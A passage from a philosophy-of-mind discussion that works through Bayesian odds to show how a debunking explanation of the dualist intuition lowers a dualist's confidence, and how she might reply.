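and the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.5. Starting from even odds, she should think that dualism has a probability of 60 per cent, not 75. If she thinks the explanation has only a one in ten chance of being right, the ratio is 2.5 and she can stay at about 71 per cent.

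The dualist can reply by showing that the explanation fails, as Bogardus tries to do, or by finding evidence for dualism that does not come from the same intuition. To persuade a physicalist, she also has to defend her figure of 0.3, since he may think people would very probably have the intuition even if physicalism were true.
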